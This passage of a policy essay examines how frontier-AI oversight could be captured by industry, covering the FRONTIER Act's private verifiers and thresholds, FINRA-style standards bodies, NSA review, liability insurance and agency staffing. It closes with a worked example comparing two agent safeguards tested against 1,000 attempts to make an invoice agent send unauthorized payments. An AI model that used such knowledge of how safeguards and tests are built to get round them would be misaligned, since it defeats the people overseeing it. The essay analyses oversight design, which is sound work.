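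An IVO would not be liable for carelessness, so it would owe nothing if it missed an obvious mismatch in a developer's records, as TÜV Rheinland did with PIP's. It would also owe nothing for property damage, even if it had deliberately hidden a flaw that let a model carry out a $3 billion cyberattack. The bill's fines apply to developers, but an IVO that knowingly misrepresented its findings would risk its licence and perhaps prosecution under general laws against lying to the government.

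The case for some protection is reasonable. A firm with $20 million in assets cannot insure a trillion-dollar catastrophe, and good engineers may refuse to sign reports that could bankrupt them. A cap on damages would address that concern while leaving the IVO something to lose. The bill gives developers no immunity, so it is less generous to them than SB 813 would have been.

Outsiders would have trouble spotting a lenient IVO, because the bill exempts assessment reports and supporting materials from freedom-of-information law. The public would see only the copy that the developer publishes, and the developer could remove trade secrets, security details and descriptions of its safeguards. The Under Secretary must review a redaction if the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks it is too broad, but journalists and researchers have no right to such a review.

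Much of that secrecy is necessary because the reports would describe weaknesses in developers' safeguards. But the exemption covers whole reports when it could cover only the dangerous parts. A group such as Protect Democracy, which sued over the White House's testing framework, could obtain little by suing for these reports.

State attorneys general offer some protection against a captured federal agency. They can opt in to receive IVOs' reports and can sue developers for fines. But if the US Attorney General sues over the same violations, the state's case has to wait. A federal official who wanted to help a developer could file a weak case and settle it cheaply.

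Employees have less protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no channel to report violations. Members of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident, and an employee could presumably do the same. But that route would not clearly cover an engineer who saw a manager pressure the IVO to change its report. The bill also contains no protection from retaliation.

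### A threshold that can only rise

The 10²⁶ threshold determines which companies and models the bill covers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the count includes the original training run and later substantial modifications. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the same number, which hardly any model had reached at the time.

The bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations no longer covers every model at the frontier. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic would presumably still count as a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough. But the bill's reports, safety frameworks and incident rules apply to frontier models, so most of that year's Claude models would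 have fallen outside them if Anthropic counts operations the way the bill does. A developer that kept every model below the threshold would not be covered by the bill at all, whatever its revenue.

The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, which is strange because the bill tells the Under Secretary to set it at a level that covers the dangerous models and to account for more efficient algorithms. Suppose the computing power needed for the same performance halves each year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in two years and half of that in three. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model without being covered, and the agency would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

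This rule would suit industry, but it isn't evidence of capture. Its drafters may have wanted to keep cheaper computing from bringing small companies under the bill. The same one-way power covers the revenue and spending tests, where it makes more sense because of inflation. But a captured agency could use the power to exempt more models, and an honest agency could not use it to bring any of them back under the bill.

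### One official's emergency power

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could reject the advice. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Anyone who knowingly defied an order could face ten years in prison.

The process would be fairer than the one that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June 2026. The Secretary would normally have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. Congress would get a copy of the order within three days. After Fable 5 went offline, the Institute for Law & AI argued that Congress should replace the government's improvised use of older powers, which gave the company no due process.

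The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might avoid it by citing another reason, such as export control. Courts could hear only constitutional objections until a provisional order became final. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, so a similar shutdown could begin and end before a judge considered whether the evidence supported it.

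Giving the decision to one person makes political control easier and leaves a company only one person to persuade. A rival could lobby for an order, but an order would require written reasons and a report to Congress. Lobbying against an order would leave much less of a record. If an IVO warned of an imminent catastrophe and the Secretary did nothing, the bill would not require the Secretary to explain why to anyone. Such inaction would be hard to detect, as with the SEC investigations that never became cases. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring a written answer to every warning.

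### OpenAI's support and the November rewrite

In September the Washington Examiner reported that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act, according to the opinion newsletter amuse on X (*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*). OpenAI's own proposal for a federal framework includes third-party audits by certified assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes that proposal for relying on assessors and test methods that do not yet exist and would take years to develop.

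The newsletter warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could become a barrier to entry, and gives the example of a town with three qualified bridge inspectors and a nine-month wait. The bill allows time for the first IVOs to open, but after that, a company that becomes very large has only 90 days to hire one. If the wait were nine months, the fines could reach about $180 million. A company with $5 billion in revenue could probably survive this, so the barrier would mostly protect very large companies from competitors that are only slightly smaller.

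Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and considers third-party audits insufficient on their own. OpenAI might prefer private verifiers because it could choose among them, and perhaps also because it had just been through a government review with secret rules. Anthropic has taken a similar line on audits, and Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* quotes its statement that "self-assessment is not enough". CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the bill.

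A company's support for the bill does not show that the company shaped the text. The sponsors published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June and introduced the narrower bill in July. Comparing the two versions' clauses on immunity, thresholds and the choice of IVO could help settle whether a company influenced the text.

The bill's treatment of state law has been its most contested part. The July version would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor, says this would avoid a patchwork of rules. It would also prevent states from stepping in with such rules if the federal agency became lenient. On November 19, Trahan, the Democratic sponsor, released a summary of a revised version that would let stronger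 state laws stand, with the full text to follow.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

H.R. 9925 had not passed the House by the start of December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a July 23 referral to two House committees. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and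 Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to chair the bill's main House committee, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026).

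## Other designs meant to limit capture

Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest AI developers would choose and pay its own verifier. Congress could instead give the job to a single industry-funded body, to a government agency, or to insurers who would lose money if they misjudged a developer. Each of these designs would block some channels of influence and leave others open. Two of the best-known proposals come from the heads of AI companies, who know the technology well and have a lot to gain from the choice.

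### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for the most advanced models. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers have to join FINRA and pay for it, and the SEC supervises it. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, gives these details:

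- The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.
- Most of the money would probably come from industry, so that the body could afford top engineers and large-scale tests.
- The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and only models that scored above certain thresholds would need a review. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.
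- Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US.
- The body would write its first tests in consultation with the leading labs. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train models to pass.

Peers' *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft praised the idea. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The White House was soon reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

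If all developers had to use a single certification body, they could not shop for a lenient one. The exemption would spare many small developers the cost of approval. But labs that help write the first tests can influence which dangers the tests cover, and Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned this kind of agenda-setting more than any other channel of influence. Keeping the tests secret would solve one problem, but a company that failed could not tell whether the test was unfair.

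Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, points out that the threshold for membership would determine who pays to comply and who votes on the rules, so established companies would want to set it to their own advantage. Thomas would therefore let the supervising agency set it.

### How independent FINRA has been

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed its dealers. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that dealers had undue influence over the association, which had not properly enforced its rules against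 them. The association had to give outsiders at least half the seats on its board and spend an extra $100 million on oversight over five years.

Supervision worked in the end, but only after two academics noticed a pattern in public prices. Nobody publishes comparable data about AI safety systems.

FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, according to Thomas. If two of the public governors usually sided with industry, industry would usually win votes 12 to 10. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes a concern about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest that pull the board away from public priorities.

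Some evidence also points to industry influence in a narrower part of FINRA's work, the arbitration of disputes between customers and brokers. FINRA gives both sides a random list of arbitrators, and each side can strike names from it. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined about 9,000 cases and found that industry-friendly arbitrators were 40% more likely to be selected than consumer-friendly ones, apparently because brokerages knew the arbitrators' records better than customers did. An AI body that assigned evaluators at random shouldn't let developers strike names.

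FINRA has missed serious fraud too. Its 2009 review found that at least five sources had warned it between 2003 and 2005 about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar investment fraud. But the SEC had suspected Stanford since 1997 and was just as slow, so this case doesn't show that a government agency would have done better.

Thomas's version of an AI FINRA has several safeguards. Developers would elect the industry governors together, so that no company had its own seat. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervising agency could write one. Both safeguards are sensible, but the agency's power to write the rule is probably more important, because companies that can delay a rule indefinitely don't need to capture the people drafting it.

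Another of Thomas's safeguards could backfire because it gives industry a veto over the independent governors, who are supposed to be able to outvote it. Thomas would require each candidate for independent governor to win a majority of both the industry governors and the independent ones, to make sure that industry respects the people chosen.

Thomas also argues that each developer would want the body to scrutinize its rivals. This is plausible when a rule costs one company more than another, but when a rule is expensive for all of them, they may prefer to leave each other alone, as the Nasdaq dealers did.

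### Splitting the work three ways

Nguyen and colleagues think a balanced board is not enough. They would split the work into three parts, each with its own organizations and funding. Neutral funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations, perhaps with security expertise from the research organization RAND and civil rights expertise from the Center for Democracy & Technology.

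Under this arrangement, a developer could not use its funding to weaken the definition of safety. The proposal would also bind developers to provide both funding and model access for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a harsh report.

Nobody has tested the whole arrangement. The closest evidence is from Gujarat's audit reform, which supports keeping developers' money away from evaluators but doesn't show whether the specifications also need separate funding.

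Finding neutral funding may also be difficult, since critics object even to METR's foundation funding. Government funding would avoid that dispute, but whoever controls the budget could then influence the specifications.

Companies can also influence certification in a less obvious way, by paying for the testing equipment. Engineers have to decide what the equipment records, and a company that funds it may get equipment that suits its own product. If the equipment records only an agent's messages, evaluators can't use it to measure a safeguard that limits payments from the agent's bank account.

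### An agency that can block a model

Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers an agency more like the FAA. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the main difference from Hassabis's proposal is that Amodei's agency could block releases from its first day. OpenAI's proposal is weaker than both on this point because its evaluators could not block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

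*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed at which AI can improve itself, and a rule to keep capabilities from advancing faster than safety. Under the speed limit, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that the government could block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

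The power to block a model would give an unfavorable report consequences, but it wouldn't protect the people writing the report. InfoCom says either government agencies or licensed private testers would run the mandatory tests. If developers could choose among the private testers, the client-pays problem would return.

Amodei also wants to leave existing liability law in place and let states pass stricter rules, which would make capturing the federal agency less valuable. Injured people could still sue a developer that had complied with a weak federal rule, and states could act if the agency became too friendly with industry.

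In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's earlier version of the plan partly because Anthropic was winning the AI race. The objection has some force even if Amodei is sincere, because making every developer wait the same 90 days, for example, keeps the leading company ahead.

The details of Anthropic's earlier legislative framework are harder to explain as self-interest. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. It would therefore cover a lab that spent billions on research and sold nothing, while the FRONTIER Act's stricter duties would not. A company that wanted to escape regulation would presumably have chosen a higher threshold.

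The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts that it is strong enough. A developer could write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much. Mowshowitz says Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as the real one.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, who prefers government review, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10 with the Republican Mike Lawler. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before releasing them. The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30 days. Developers could generally release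 a model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. A government tester also has no client to lose. But the NSA has its own interests, as the Dual_EC_DRBG affair suggests, and might want to keep quiet about a flaw useful for spying. The bill also focuses on what a model can do, so a good review would not show that the safety harness around the model works.

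A slow review would also favour large companies, as slow drug reviews do. The newsletter amuse on X asks whether a new lab could meet its obligations before its money ran out. A start-up with $12 million that spends $1 million a month would use a sixth of its money during a 60-day review.

Gottheimer's bill lets a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline. This protects start-ups from delays, but it also gives companies that dislike scrutiny a reason to lobby for a small NSA budget. If the NSA can finish six reviews in 60 days and developers submit nine models, three could be released without a completed review. The FDA's experience suggests that examiners would also hurry the reviews they did finish, although researchers still dispute whether hurried drug approvals were less safe.

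The record of public agencies is too mixed to settle the choice, since the federal bank examiners were strict but the Civil Aeronautics Board was captured.

### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

The Institute for Law & AI published a proposal to make developers buy liability insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake would judge their safety. For example, if an insurer charges a developer $10 million a year for $500 million of cover, and the chance of a claim for the full amount is 1% a year, the insurer expects to pay out $5 million a year and keep $5 million. If it overlooks a flaw that raises the chance to 4%, its expected payout rises to $20 million a year, and its expected loss is $10 million. A certifier that overlooked the same flaw would still collect its fee, and would lose nothing unless someone found out and held it responsible.

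The developer still chooses and pays the insurer, but insurance makes leniency expensive for the insurer. This only works if developers are legally liable for the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance will probably fail without liability, since companies have little reason to buy protection against costs they never have to pay.

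There is good evidence from petrol stations, which store fuel in underground tanks that can leak into drinking water. Michigan used to pay for clean-ups from a state fund, but then made tank owners rely on private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%, because owners replaced or closed old tanks before they failed.

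Insurers could price coverage for those tanks because there were thousands of them and leaks were common. An invoice agent's harness might be similar, since it handles many payments and a typical loss is small. Catastrophes from frontier models are very different. If an accident would cost $1 trillion and the policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer bears 0.05% of the loss. A flaw that raises the annual chance of catastrophe from 1% to 2% costs the insurer an extra $5 million a year on average, and everyone else almost $10 billion.

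A larger policy would help, but no insurer has $1 trillion. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers excluding AI from their policies. It proposes a federal database of AI incidents, because insurers can't set prices without loss records. It also recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for the largest losses, like the one for nuclear power.

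Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law, each reactor's operator buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators share the excess, up to a total of about $16 billion. Operators therefore have a reason to worry about one another's safety. AI developers in a similar pool might welcome strict inspection of their rivals. But the law also limits what operators owe, and an industry could use its influence to keep such a limit low.

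Trout (2024) proposes that the government act as the insurer, through a compulsory programme in which developers of the largest models pay a fee for each training run, priced according to risk. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the methods. Computing power is easy to measure and hard to negotiate over, which helps limit capture. However, two developers using the same adjusted amount would pay the same fee even if one had much better safeguards. A discount for good safeguards would fix that, but someone would have to judge the safeguards, and developers would lobby that person.

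Insurers can also protect themselves without making anyone safer. In a second article from the Institute for Law & AI, an employee of an AI insurance start-up asks whether insurers will spread good practices or just use legal tactics to shield their customers from claims. If lawyers cost an insurer less than engineers, it would probably hire the lawyers.

### Jobs, pay and budgets

Whichever body does the work will need rules for its own staff. One such rule is a waiting period, which stops officials from joining the industry for a time after they leave government. In US banking, for instance, a senior examiner has to wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined.

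Banning officials from joining only the companies they examined would miss some of the problem, since patent examiners also favoured nearby firms that never hired them. To remove the temptation to favour possible employers, an AI agency would need to ban moves to any developer, which could be costly for examiners. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. If an examiner could earn that at a lab and $250,000 elsewhere, a one-year ban would cost them $750,000. Many good engineers would refuse to join an agency on those terms.

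The ban might also remove a reason to work hard, since SEC lawyers who later joined specialist defence firms had been tougher than their colleagues. This evidence is indirect, because none of it compares agencies with and without a ban. A ban of about a year, with higher pay to compensate, seems a reasonable compromise.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules so that evaluators don't treat the job as a step towards working at a lab. Pay and promotion within an agency seem to affect enforcement. The economist Joseph Kalmenovitz found that SEC lawyers who stood to gain more from a promotion worked on more enforcement cases and obtained tougher settlements.

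Cybersecurity Dive reports that a House bill would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, pay technical experts above normal government limits and give it $300 million over three years. That is ten times its current annual budget. Employing 100 engineers at $1 million a year each would use all of the bill's $100 million a year, leaving nothing for computing. In-house engineers reduce information capture because they can check a developer's claims, but they don't help if their managers ignore them, as FAA managers ignored their own engineers when overseeing Boeing.

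Funding is harder to design well. Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela found signs that federal bank supervisors were more lenient with banks that paid them higher fees. The Office of Thrift Supervision got at least 12% of its revenue from a single bank, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008. If six AI developers paid equal shares of an agency's budget, each would provide about 17%. Each would have less power than Washington Mutual in one respect, because a bank could switch to another supervisor and take its fees with it.

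Annual appropriations from Congress avoid that dependence but let the industry lobby legislators to cut an agency's budget. Thomas suggests a levy on companies that sell computing power, with minimum and maximum rates set by law. Spreading the cost over all their customers would reduce any one developer's influence over the agency. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell much of the world's computing power and also build AI models, so the agency would still depend on the AI industry. The minimum rate would protect the agency better than spreading the cost, because nobody could cut its budget to punish a decision without changing the law.

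### Outsiders who can see and object

An agency that publishes its reasons gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes and makes favouritism harder to hide. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* cites NIST's search for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. After a scandal over its random-number standard, NIST ran the search as a public competition and explained its choices. In 2022 outside researchers broke two of the leading candidates, including SIKE, which they broke in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

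Cryptography is unusually suited to this, because a good encryption method stays secure when everyone knows how it works. AI tests mostly have to stay secret while they are in use, but an agency could get some of the benefit by publishing each test after retiring it, along with the scores and the reasons for each approval. That would be too late to help a company the agency had already rejected, but it would show whether the agency had treated companies equally.

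Publication only helps if someone has the time and money to read the documents. In the early 1990s, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed tripartism, in which a public-interest group becomes a third party alongside the regulator and the company. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and have the same right to go to court. A company that had won over the regulator would have to win over the group as well. To make that harder, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted groups to compete for the role, so that a rival could replace a group that had become too close to industry.

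Many US states similarly have a publicly funded advocate who represents customers when electricity prices are set. The economist Stephen Littlechild found that settlements negotiated by Florida's advocate produced most of the price cuts at the state's large electricity companies, worth billions of dollars. We don't know what the regulator would have done alone, but the advocate clearly affected the bargaining. No one has shown a comparable effect for most safeguards against capture.

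An advocate for electricity customers has an easier job than an advocate for the public on AI safety would, since customers can see whether their bills went down. A group representing the public on AI safety would need its own engineers, security clearances and probably several million dollars a year. It would also have to decide whose interests to represent, since hospitals that want a new product soon and people who fear a catastrophe might want opposite decisions from the agency. Nguyen and colleagues propose reserving seats for public-interest organizations and protecting funding for studies of issues such as privacy. This helps with setting the agenda but doesn't give those organizations the right to sue.

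### A new harness and an old test

Consider again the start-up whose harness gives an invoice agent single-use payment credentials. The leading harness on the market is an incumbent's, and it uses a filter to read the agent's messages and stop suspicious ones. The agency wrote its official test when filters were the only products available. It tries to make the agent send 1,000 unauthorized payment instructions, and a harness passes if it stops at least 950 before they leave the agent. Suppose the results are these:

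| Out of 1,000 attempts | Incumbent's filter | Start-up's credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions stopped before leaving the agent | 970 | 0 |
| Unauthorized payments completed | 30 | 4 |

The start-up's product is safer but fails the test completely, because the test counts messages and the product's safeguard works when the bank refuses the payment. This could be an honest mistake by the agency. It would be capture if the incumbent had known about the start-up's design and pressed the agency to count messages instead of payments.

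Hassabis's exemption might not help the start-up, because it is meant for weaker models and this harness surrounds someone else's frontier model. The start-up also might not be a member of the standards body, in which case it would have no vote on the test. Thomas's supervising agency could order the body to write a new rule, if the start-up could get the agency's attention.

Separate funding for specifications would give the start-up a better chance. A group with no product to sell might require that fewer than 1% of unauthorized payments go through, a standard only the start-up would meet. But evaluators would still need equipment that follows a payment to the bank, and the incumbent might have paid for equipment that records only messages.

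A government agency with a strict deadline would refuse the start-up quickly. Waiting periods wouldn't help, because nobody in this example is looking for a job. An engineer on staff might notice the mistake, and published reasons would let the start-up explain it to others. A public-interest group with access to the test results could challenge the refusal if it understood the product.

An insurer would have a financial reason to notice that the start-up's harness prevents more fraud losses. If a customer faced 1,000 attempted frauds a year at $5,000 each, the insurer would expect to pay $150,000 with the incumbent's harness and $20,000 with the start-up's. It could offer the start-up's customers a lower price, perhaps with a small policy until it had more data. Customers still couldn't buy the start-up's harness without the agency's approval if the law required it.

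The most direct solution is to let applicants propose a different test. The FAA, for example, can approve an aircraft design that doesn't meet the letter of a rule if other features make it equally safe. A harness agency could give the start-up 30 days to propose a test that counts completed payments, have an independent laboratory run both products through it, and publish its decision.

Incumbents would use the same procedure to ask for easier tests, and the agency's staff could grant those requests as favours. Testing every approved product the same way would discourage this, because an easier test would also help the incumbent's rivals. In this example, testing both products the same way would also show that the incumbent's harness let through 30 unauthorized payments while the start-up's let through 4. The incumbent would then have good reason to oppose any new test, so the agency should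 ask it for evidence that counting messages protects customers better than counting payments.
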